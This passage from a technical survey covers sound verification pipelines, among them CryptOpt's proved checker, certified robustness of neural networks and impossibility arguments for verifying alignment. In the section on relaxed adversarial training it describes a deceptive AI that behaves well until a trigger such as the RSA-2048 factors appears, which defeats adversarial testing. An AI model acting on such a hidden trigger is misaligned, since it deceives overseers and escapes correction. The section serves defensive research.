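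Dalrymple relied on this property when discussing his Open Agency Architecture, an earlier version of the Safeguarded AI plan. He wanted AI systems to serve as heuristics in algorithms such as branch-and-bound and SMT solvers (programs that decide logical formulas about numbers and data), where the quality of the heuristic affects performance but not correctness. He also argued that speeding up bound calculations would be a poor way for AI systems to coordinate with each other or seek power in the world. The correctness claim follows from the structure of the algorithm, as long as trusted code computes or checks the bounds and confirms that the cases cover everything. No theorem supports the claim about power, which is a judgment about how much an AI system could achieve through such a narrow role.

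### CryptOpt: a random search with a proved checker

Cryptographic software spends much of its time on arithmetic modulo large primes. Programmers often write these routines by hand in assembly language, because compilers produce slower code, but a mistake can break the security of everything that uses them. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that writes the assembly automatically. The specification is that the assembly must compute the same function as a high-level source program, and the objective is speed on a particular processor.

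Nobody has an exact formula for running time, because it depends on how a processor schedules instructions and uses its caches, and manufacturers do not document all of this. CryptOpt therefore times each program by running it. The optimiser starts with a random implementation of the routine and changes one thing at a time, such as the order of two operations or the instruction that performs an addition. It runs the old and new versions repeatedly in a random order, compares their median times, and keeps the new version unless it is slower. Each search tries 1,000 changes from each of 20 starting points, then another 180,000 on the best of them.

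The checker examines only the final program. It runs the assembly and an intermediate version of the source on symbols instead of actual inputs, and builds a graph in which expressions it can show to be equal, such as the same three numbers added in different orders, share a node. It accepts if the outputs of both programs end at the same nodes. Checking took between 0.06 seconds and a little over five minutes per routine, averaged over ten processors. The checker rejects even correct programs if they contain a jump, but this matters little because the routines don't need jumps.

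#### What is proved and what is measured

Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq. If it accepts, the assembly leaves the right values in the output locations, preserves the registers it is supposed to preserve, and does not alter other memory. The proof relies on a formal model of the processor's instructions, so the trusted base includes that model, Coq and the hardware. A separate verified compiler, Fiat Cryptography, connects the intermediate version to the original source program. The random search is outside the trusted base. Its designers still restricted it to changes that should preserve the program's meaning, so they expected the check always to succeed in normal use.

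In measurements across nine prime fields and ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as the output of the compiler GCC and 1.40 times as fast as that of Clang. For multiplication in the field used by Bitcoin, it was 2.62 times as fast as GCC's, but in two larger fields it was 2% and 3% slower. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that in long routines a single small change affects the running time too little to guide the search.

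They also report an average speed-up of 1.04 over hand-written assembly in a Bitcoin library, but that code did not go through the checker, because they had no matching intermediate program to compare it with, so it lacks the guarantee that the other routines have. Protection against timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes, also has weaker support than correctness does, because the checker's main theorem covers only values and memory. The argument about timing relies on the kinds of change that the search makes, so it depends partly on the search, which does not need to be trusted for the correctness proof.

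No result shows that any of these programs is the fastest possible, and some are not. In a test of a complete operation on Curve25519, a widely used elliptic curve, replacing hand-written routines in the OpenSSL library with CryptOpt's reduced the running time of one version from 530,000 to 524,000 processor cycles but increased that of another from 455,000 to 461,000. The fastest implementation tested, from another project, took 452,000.

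Proofs of optimality exist for very short programs. Denali, a tool that Kuepper and colleagues describe, uses a mathematical model of a processor and a solver that tries to refute statements such as "no program can compute this in at most 8 cycles". By trying different numbers of cycles, it finds the fastest possible program. The proof depends on the accuracy of the model, which CryptOpt avoids needing by measuring how fast programs run on real hardware.

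STOKE, another search tool, uses a penalised objective that combines speed with an indicator of correctness, so its search can pass through incorrect programs. Kuepper and colleagues ran it on their routines. After more than three days, it had not written correct code from scratch. When they used it to improve a compiler's output instead, most attempts timed out or produced code that was malformed or computed the wrong result. The one success, a squaring routine, was still 73% slower than CryptOpt's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because STOKE was designed for programs of tens of instructions, and most of these routines have hundreds. A pipeline with a sound checker could use either search without losing soundness, but with STOKE it would mostly have returned the fallback.

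### When training misses its own objective

The searches so far at least try to improve a stated score. If the optimiser is a trained neural network, even that is in doubt. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually achieves the best value of the objective it was trained on. They give three reasons why it fails in practice:

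- A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution (*approximation error*).
- The training data are a finite and often biased sample of the situations the model will meet (*estimation error*).
- The training algorithm stops before it finds the best setting of the network's parameters (*optimisation error*).

They consider estimation error the most serious, because it changes the objective itself. A model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may learn to rely on the leaves behind them, and then fail when the background is unusual. They conclude that a trained model almost certainly does not satisfy its objective, however well its developers specified it.

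This account of training is hard to dispute. In a propose-and-check pipeline, it means that the optimiser may perform badly. In the scalar example, a network that had learned to propose numbers near 1.0 would be useless, because the verifier would reject everything it proposed. A network that always proposed 0.3 would have its answers accepted, but they would be poor. Neither network could make the pipeline return 0.9, because soundness does not depend on the network having learned what its trainers intended.

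Maier and colleagues also argue that the errors become dangerous under strong optimisation. When a system strongly optimises a score that only approximates what its developers want, the difference between the score and the real goal can come to dominate, and raising the score further can make the real outcome worse. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how far they optimise. In a pipeline, the same could happen with the relaxed objective, producing candidates that score well in the search but are worse for the user. A sound verifier rejects any candidate that violates the specification, but it doesn't stop the quality of accepted candidates from falling.

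A dual bound does limit one part of that loss. Maier and colleagues measure a model's average shortfall, over all the situations it might meet, against an ideal solution that nobody can compute. A checked upper bound instead limits the shortfall of a single answer. If a network proposes 0.8 and the verifier confirms that no permitted value exceeds 0.833, the user knows that the answer is within 0.034 of the best, however badly the network was trained.

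Maier and colleagues' argument is a stronger objection to other parts of a pipeline. If the verifier is itself a trained model, the same three errors can cause false acceptances, which break soundness. They also treat misspecification, where the formal objective fails to capture what the developers meant, as a separate problem that would remain even if training worked perfectly. A verifier that enforces a badly written specification has the same problem, which better training of the optimiser would not fix.

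## Certified robustness: checking a candidate against every perturbation

In the scalar example, one multiplication covered a whole interval because the worst case was plainly at *a* = 1.2. Nobody can find a neural network's worst case by inspection. A network that classifies photographs well may change its answer when the pixels change too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered images *adversarial examples*. Even a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 numbers that an adversary could change at once.

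### The certified property

A classifier gives every possible label a score and answers with the label that scores highest. Write *f*ᵢ(*x*) for the score of label *i* on image *x*, and *k* for the correct label. The *margin* is the correct label's lead over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{i \neq k} f_i(x).$$

The network is right when the margin is positive. Certified robustness extends this requirement from one image to a set. The usual set, *B*ε(*x*), contains every image in which no colour value differs from its value in *x* by more than ε, and the specification is

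$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x).$$

Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps. The verifier only has to prove that the lowest margin in the set is above zero, so it doesn't have to find that margin's exact value.

In certified robustness, the training algorithm is the optimiser and the trained network is the candidate. Researchers in this field call a successful proof a certificate, whether or not it comes with data that a second program could check.

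### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches the set for a counterexample. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every colour value in the direction that makes the network do worse, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. If the attack finds an image with a negative margin, the specification is false. Otherwise, the lowest margin it reached is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

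Suppose the input is a single number between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1 everywhere except within 0.001 of *x* = 0.3, where it dips to −1. A few neurons are enough to produce this shape. The slope is zero at nearly every starting point, so an attack that follows the slope has no direction to move in. Random sampling will also usually miss the dip unless it takes a great many samples.

SobolBox competed in the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. It samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and claims a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these proof claims "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that 55 of SobolBox's main-track results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, against seven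 for the other six tools combined.

The competition also included SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which the designers hid counterexamples that gradient attacks rarely find. Every property in it is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

### Interval propagation

A verifier can compute with whole ranges of values instead of searching. *Interval bound propagation* starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. This takes little compute, but the ranges can be much too wide.

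Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons. Both compute relu(*x*), which is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output, which will serve as the margin, is

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.5.$$

The true value of *y* is always 0.5. Interval propagation bounds each hidden neuron to [0, 1], so their difference can range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, which places *y* in [−0.5, 1.5]. Because the lower bound is negative, the verifier rejects a robust network. The bounds are too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent. An output of −0.5 would require the first neuron to be 0 while the second is 1, and no input produces that combination.

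### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation tracks such connections. For each neuron, the verifier stores a range and two linear expressions, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. DeepPoly and CROWN are well-known methods of this kind. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for DeepPoly.

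If a neuron's input *x* is positive throughout its range, relu(*x*) is exactly *x*, and if *x* is negative throughout, relu(*x*) is exactly 0. The verifier loses precision only when the range [*l*, *u*] includes both signs. The upper line then joins the two ends of the curve, which gives *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), or (*x* + 1)/2 in the example. For the lower line, the verifier can use *αx* with any slope *α* from 0 to 1.

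To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. In a deeper network it repeats this, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. Here one round is enough:

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.5 \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x.$$

With *α* = 0, the choice Singh and colleagues describe, the lowest value over the interval is −0.5, no better than before. With *α* = ½, the terms in *x* cancel and the bound rises to 0, which still doesn't prove that *y* is positive.

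α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, looks for good slopes by gradient ascent. As with the multipliers in the dual bounds, nobody has to trust that search, because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

### Branch-and-bound for networks

The rest of the gap comes from the ReLU's bend at zero, and the verifier can close the gap by splitting the interval there. When *x* is at least 0, both neurons equal *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* + 0.5 = 0.5. When *x* is at most 0, both neurons are 0 and *y* is still 0.5. The two cases cover the whole interval, which completes the proof. Splitting without the linear terms would not be enough, because interval propagation on the half from 0 to 1 still gives [−0.5, 1.5].

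For larger networks, this becomes branch-and-bound, as in the packing example, but the verifier branches on neurons instead of items. It picks a neuron whose input can have either sign, splits the case in two by that sign, and computes a lower bound on the margin in each half. It can drop a case once the lower bound is above zero, even if the bound is far from the true minimum, and it stops early if it finds a real counterexample.

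Given enough time, this procedure settles every question about a ReLU network. However, 40 undecided neurons can produce more than a trillion cases, and exact verification is NP-hard in general. Practical verifiers therefore have a time limit, and a pipeline must treat a timeout as a rejection.

The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It optimises the slopes and uses the conditions created by each split, such as "this neuron's input is positive", when computing the linear bounds. It runs on graphics processors, so it can bound many cases at once. According to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on this design.

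### Which way a relaxation may err

All these methods simplify the network, and they remain sound because the simplification errs in one direction only. Suppose *f* is one layer of the network and *f*# is the verifier's rule for that layer. If *A* is the set of values that the verifier considers possible before the layer, then soundness requires

$$C \subseteq A \;\Rightarrow\; f(C) \subseteq f^{\#}(A)$$

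for every set *C* of values that can really occur. When every layer's rule meets this condition, the final set is an over-approximation of the network's real outputs. A looser rule can therefore cause a rejection but, rounding errors aside, never a false acceptance.

The rules themselves can come from an untrusted source. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had a large language model propose rules and accepted only those that an automated solver proved sound. This produced a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, a function used inside some networks. They knew of no earlier DeepPoly rule for it in the literature. The solver's proof covers the mathematics of the rule but not the program that later applies it.

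A sound verifier must never underestimate the worst case, but an optimiser's estimate may be too high or too low. Researchers found this freedom useful when they began training networks to be easier to verify.

### Certified training

The most common defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which attacks the network throughout training and adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. The resulting networks are hard to attack but also hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, it classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

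*Certified training* builds the verifier's calculation into the training. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The ideal loss here would be the worst one in the perturbation set, but computing that is as hard as exact verification. An attack gives an underestimate and a verifier gives an overestimate:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}.$$

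Adversarial training reduces the first of these, and the original form of certified training reduces the last. At each step, this form of certified training propagates intervals through the network and compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. It computes the loss from these differences and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The small network above shows this effect. Its output multiplies one hidden neuron by 1 and the other by −1. If training shrinks these weights to 0.4 and −0.4, the output is still 0.5 for every input, but interval propagation now gives [0.1, 0.9] and the verifier accepts. The new network computes the same function, so it is no more robust, but it is easier to verify. Certified training changes the network itself to make verification easier, whereas Necula and Lee's compiler attached hints to its output.

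On real images, certified training changes the function too, and usually makes the network less accurate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at ε = 2/255. The adversarially trained network classifies 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The network with certified training classifies 79.21% of unaltered images correctly and 68.39% under attack, and the verifier certifies 65.08%. The second network is therefore robust on between 65.08% and 68.39% of images. The first could be robust on almost any share up to 72.41%, so it may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it.

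#### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with loose interval bounds has produced better networks than training with the linear methods, even though a tighter bound brings the training loss closer to the true worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains this by how the bounds behave when the weights change slightly. In its experiments, CROWN's bounds jumped. Those of DeepZ, another tight method, did not jump, but they were highly sensitive to small changes from very early in training. Interval bounds have no jumps.

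CROWN's bounds can jump when it switches from one lower line to another. For a neuron whose input can have either sign, it uses either the line 0 or the line *x*, whichever fits the ReLU more closely over the input range. For the range [−1.01, 1] it uses 0, whose lowest value is 0. For [−1, 1.01] it uses *x*, whose lowest value is −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move a bound by a whole unit. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not reflect such a jump in advance.

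A relaxation that is good for checking candidates can thus be bad for finding them. Practitioners currently train with loose interval bounds, then verify with tight linear bounds and branch-and-bound. This may change, because the difficulty of training with tight bounds seems to lie in today's training algorithms. De Palma cites work showing that tighter bounds allow networks to represent more functions, as well as attempts to smooth the loss so that training can use those bounds.

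#### Training on an unsound loss

The next improvement came from giving up soundness during training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted mixture of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR computes interval bounds only over a small box around an image found by an attack. Both losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust.

Nevertheless, the verifier certifies more of the resulting networks' answers. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it is 55.99% for pure interval training and 64.41% for MTL-IBP. Melis and colleagues reach 65.08% by combining the interval loss with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one on attacked images.

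The interval loss needs only a small weight in the mixture. Melis and colleagues tested weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply below a certain weight because the verifier could no longer prove much about the network.

### Current results

The table shows recent certified accuracies for seven-layer convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

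| Image set | ε | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |

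Certification is close to solved for handwritten digits, even with large perturbations. For photographs, certified accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation or the number of classes grows. SortNet, a different kind of network, does better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 40.39%. Its architecture limits how fast the output can change with the input, which provides part of the robustness proof.

Progress has also been slower than the number of new methods suggests. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers usually publish one setting per method, although each method can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy. After tuning several methods across the range of trade-offs, they found that recent advances were much smaller than claimed, especially for larger perturbations. This fits Melis and colleagues'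 comparison, in which well-tuned interval training, the oldest method in this line, certifies 35.28% of images at 8/255, about half a percentage point less than the newest.

VNN-COMP tests the verifiers on networks that other people have trained. In the main track in 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, which required the best result on all 16 groups of problems. It settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points. These totals are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of some groups had removed the easy images in advance.

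The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the property may let only a few inputs vary. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. One group of image generators has up to 68 million parameters, but also only five inputs. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, and the verifier has 100 seconds for each image. The largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, was in a secondary track, and some of its problems let only one pixel change. The same track included vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models. They had at most 76,000 parameters and were tested at ε = 1/255.

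The perturbations can also be tiny. In one group of problems about indoor robots, the task is to check whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### What the certificate covers

Each certificate covers one input and one set of perturbations. A proof for a photograph at 2/255 does not cover a perturbation of 3/255, a rotation or another photograph. A certified accuracy of 65% is therefore an average over test images, and a user who wants a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier on it.

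For a new image, the correct label is usually unknown, so the verifier can only check that the network gives the same answer under every permitted perturbation. A pipeline could return the answers that pass and refer the others to a person. This would guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes a returned answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

A classifier that answers "cat" to every image would pass every stability check, because no perturbation changes its answer, but it would be useless. Certified accuracy would show this, since only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show cats and the classifier would score 10%.

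The set may also differ from what people have in mind when they ask for robustness. One group of problems in VNN-COMP concerns a small network that has to recognise certain sentences, such as users asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them, and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence. But a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside it. (*Randomised smoothing*, another way to certify networks, has the same dependence on a stated set, and its certificates hold only with high probability.)

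### Relaxed adversarial training

For an advanced AI system, the inputs that matter may be situations that nobody can construct in advance. The AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger addresses this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. They require the system to behave "acceptably" on every input, which allows for honest mistakes and for doing nothing of interest. Christiano wants a definition of acceptability that would leave people satisfied with any system that always met it and also performed well on average, and that would not make the system much harder to build. Acceptability is therefore the specification, and average performance is the objective.

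Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that cause unacceptable behaviour and penalises the system for them. A deceptive system could defeat this by misbehaving only on a trigger that is too hard for the search to find. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. The system behaves well until its input contains the correct factors. The difficulty of factoring favours the system under test, because it can check the factors with one multiplication, while the adversary would have to find them to produce such an input during training. Someone may publish the factors years later, and the system could then misbehave.

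Christiano's remedy is to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of supplying one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. An overseer then judges how the system would behave in the situation described. Some descriptions must be excluded, such as one that stipulates inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone, because no system could be expected to pass.

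Interval propagation already contains a relaxed adversary of this kind. The bound of −0.5 in the example comes from a case where one neuron outputs 0 and its twin outputs 1. No real input can produce this case, but a network that stays within its limits even then will do so on every real input. This is a proof because interval arithmetic computes the worst such case rather than just searching for it.

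Relaxed adversarial training has no equivalent step yet. Hubinger suggests estimating, for a description *A*, the probability that an input fitting *A* will occur, and multiplying it by the probability of unacceptable behaviour if it does. But

$$P(A) \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid A) \;=\; P(A \text{ and unacceptable}) \;\le\; P(\text{unacceptable}),$$

so every description gives a lower bound on the total risk. If the adversary tries a thousand descriptions and all the products are small, the result is a thousand failed attacks. The adversary can reach inputs that an ordinary attack cannot, which is valuable, but its failure is still not a certificate.

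A certificate would need a list of descriptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ that together cover every input that can occur, and for each one a proven upper limit *b*ᵢ on the probability of unacceptable behaviour. Then

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(A_i)\, b_i.$$

If behaviour is proven acceptable for every input that fits each *A*ᵢ, then every *b*ᵢ is zero, the probabilities no longer matter, and the guarantee is as strong as the one for sound verifiers. This is branch-and-bound with descriptions as the cases. The single description "any input" would cover everything, but the overseer would then have to prove acceptable behaviour for all inputs as one case.

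The overseer would have to supply the limits *b*ᵢ. Hubinger's first condition for the overseer is that when it judges the risk to be below a threshold, the risk really is below it. This is a probabilistic form of soundness, which he says the scheme needs but does not claim to have. His overseer would be a person who consults the system under examination, or a similar arrangement, so the trusted base would include the component that the design is supposed to leave untrusted. He calls this the recursion problem, and one of his suggestions is to use an earlier version of the system that people already trust.

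Hubinger also wants the overseer to stay uncertain about any system it cannot see into. Opaque systems then fail by default, which is the right direction to err in. But the approach requires a useful system that is transparent enough to pass, and he considers this condition the most critical. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shows how a candidate can withstand most attacks and still not be transparent enough.

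One of his suggestions is to reward transparency during training, and certified training is some evidence that this can work. It took a type of network from almost no certificates to certificates for most CIFAR-10 images, but lowered its accuracy by about nine percentage points. However, the researchers had an exact formula for the margin and bounds on it that hold for any weights, and nobody has either for acceptable behaviour.

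## What a sound verifier rejects, and searches that learn from rejections

A verifier that rejects everything is sound, but a pipeline that uses it always returns the fallback. A sound pipeline's usefulness depends on its *acceptance rate*, the share of candidates that the verifier accepts.

Suppose the proposals are independent and the verifier accepts each one with probability *p*. The pipeline always makes a first try, and with probability 1 − *p* that try fails and the search is back where it started. The average number of tries *E* therefore satisfies

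$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \quad \text{so} \quad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

For a sound verifier, *p* is the chance that a proposal is correct multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts a correct proposal. If one proposal in ten is correct and the verifier accepts half of the correct ones, *p* is 0.05 and the search takes 20 tries on average. After 20 tries, 36% of searches have still found nothing, and that share doesn't fall below 1% until 90 tries. Doubling either factor halves the average number of tries, so making the verifier more complete can help as much as improving the optimiser.

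Real proposals are rarely independent. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model proposes proofs that systems such as robots and vehicles are stable or safe. On a benchmark of 105 systems, the first proposal passed for 63, or 60%. If proposals were independent and each passed at that rate, about one system would remain unsolved after five proposals. The pipeline allowed up to five per system, with feedback after each failure, and left 24 unsolved. A limit of 40 minutes per system may have cut some searches short, but the result mainly shows that an average acceptance rate can combine easy problems with nearly hopeless ones.

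### Why no verifier accepts every correct candidate

Designers sometimes give up completeness for speed or simplicity, but for many specifications they have no choice. Suppose the candidates are programs, and the specification is that they never send a certain command. For any program *P*, we can write a program *Q* that runs *P* with its outputs switched off and then sends the command. *Q* meets the specification exactly when *P* runs forever. A sound and complete verifier that always answered could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

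Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, the theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length. A sound verifier can use the text, for example by accepting only programs that contain no instruction for sending the command. It would then reject *Q* even when *P* runs forever, but it would be fast, and everything it accepted would be safe.

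Certificates let the verifier accept more proposals. The optimiser can attach a proof that *P* runs forever, and the verifier only has to check it. The optimiser does the hard work of finding the proof, and has no time limit.

Some safe programs will still have no proof acceptable to the verifier. Suppose every safe program had one. Then anyone could test a program by running it while trying every possible proof in turn. If the program was unsafe, it would eventually send the command, and if it was safe, the right proof would eventually turn up. This test would decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach the same conclusion, that some true safety claims are unprovable in any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check.

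A pipeline can usually tolerate this because it needs only one acceptable answer. The optimiser can avoid programs like *Q* and write one that is easy to prove safe.

#### Neural networks

A ReLU network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and branch-and-bound settles every question eventually. But even simple properties of these networks are NP-complete to verify, a result that Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, credits to Katz and colleagues (2017). The reason is that ReLUs can do logic. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then

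$$1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - a - b)$$

is 1 when *a* or *b* is 1, and 0 when neither is. A network can combine such pieces to evaluate any logical formula, with a few more neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A fast, exact verifier could then tell whether any input makes the formula true, and no known algorithm does that efficiently for every formula.

Deciding whether some input violates the property is NP-complete. Such an input is a short certificate that the network fails, but a network that passes may have no short certificate. To show that a network passes, the optimiser can supply a branch-and-bound proof, which lists cases with a bound for each. The verifier's work grows with the number of cases, so a proof with 1,000 cases is quick to check even if the optimiser tried many worse ways of splitting the problem before finding it. For some networks, though, even the shortest such proof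 may be too long to check.

#### Verifiers learned from examples

Requiring soundness can lead to more wrong rejections when the verifier has to be learned. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a learner that is given a finite set of verifiers, one of which is correct, and judges pieces of step-by-step reasoning one at a time. If the learner follows the majority of the verifiers not yet ruled out, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 verifiers it makes at most ten mistakes.

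A learner that must never accept a wrong argument has to reject whenever any verifier it has not yet ruled out would reject. Suppose the right verifier accepts everything, and each of the other 1,023 candidates rejects a different argument. The learner may then wrongly reject 1,023 arguments, ruling out one verifier each time. It stays sound throughout, but is of little use until it has seen many examples.

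### An impossibility argument for alignment

These limits have led to stronger claims about AI. Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can have all three of the following properties.

- *Soundness*: it certifies only systems whose alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a stated tolerance of 1.
- *Generality*: it certifies every such system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
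- *Tractability*: its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

Generality therefore means both completeness and coverage of all inputs. Agarwal supports the claim with three lemmas, each showing that if two of the properties hold, the third fails.

The first lemma is that a sound and general verifier cannot be tractable. It relies on the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem for AI systems that can run arbitrary programs. If P ≠ NP, the lemma holds and is enough for the conclusion, because it rules out having all three properties. It also proves more than Agarwal claims. Agarwal says any two of the properties are achievable together, but where Rice's theorem applies, no algorithm is both sound and general, however long it runs.

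The second lemma starts from the fact that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal workings but not its outputs. Agarwal argues that a sound verifier must treat both versions alike, although one may be aligned and the other not, so it will get one of them wrong. But another premise of the main theorem is that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The two versions compute the same thing, so under that premise they cannot differ in alignment, and no alignment score can satisfy both that premise and the lemma's.

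Agarwal's evidence doesn't show that such pairs exist either. In one example, AI agents trained on a game with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. In training they behaved like agents that wanted the coin, but they behaved differently when someone moved it, so they computed a different function from a coin-seeking agent. This is an important example of how tests can miss a difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show that two systems that behave identically on every input can differ in alignment.

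The third lemma is that a general and tractable verifier cannot be sound. Agarwal reasons that a verifier with limited time can examine only finitely many inputs, so two systems could agree on all of those inputs and differ on others. This is a good argument against certifying a system by testing it, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the network's weights, because such a verifier can use bound propagation to cover infinitely many inputs in one pass.

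#### What a filtering pipeline gives up

A propose-and-check pipeline gives up the completeness part of generality, meaning that it may reject some aligned systems. This allows it to remain sound and tractable, with certificates that can still cover every input. Agarwal accepts that allowing false rejections makes certification possible again, but mostly presents the sound and tractable option as restricting the inputs. That restriction alone doesn't make exact verification fast, since Agarwal notes that the problem is NP-complete even on a bounded set of inputs. Interval propagation is fast because it can reject robust networks.

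Gumbau Mezquita argues for a second trilemma, that no verifier for a self-improving AI system can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Verification becomes decidable if it is restricted to one finite computer, but it is still intractable in the worst case, and it becomes undecidable again if the guarantee has to cover every possible finite computer. The way out is the same as for the first trilemma. Großmann, who is sceptical that anyone can solve alignment, also stresses that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

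None of this shows that a verifier would accept any AI system that people want to use. It might pass only systems too simple to be useful, and the impossibility proofs cannot settle that. Agarwal also points out that nobody has a formal definition of alignment to check against, which is a more serious problem for such a pipeline. Giving up completeness does not help with that, because a verifier cannot be sound without a specification.

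### Learning from a counterexample

If a verifier returns only a rejection, the optimiser learns only that one candidate failed. Many verifiers reject a candidate by finding a case in which it fails, and they can return that case to the optimiser. Suppose the task is to find a number *k* such that *kx* ≥ *x*² for every *x* between 0 and 3.

1. The optimiser proposes *k* = 1. The verifier finds that this fails at *x* = 2, where *kx* is 2 but *x*² is 4. At that point the requirement is 2*k* ≥ 4, so *k* must be at least 2.
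2. The optimiser proposes *k* = 2. This fails at *x* = 3, where *kx* is 6 but *x*² is 9, so *k* must be at least 3.
3. The optimiser proposes *k* = 3. The verifier accepts, because 3*x* − *x*² = *x*(3 − *x*), which is never negative between 0 and 3.

The first counterexample ruled out every *k* below 2, not just the failed candidate *k* = 1. Narrowing a search with counterexamples in this way is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes it as pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, and notes that researchers first devised it to write software from templates and partial sketches.

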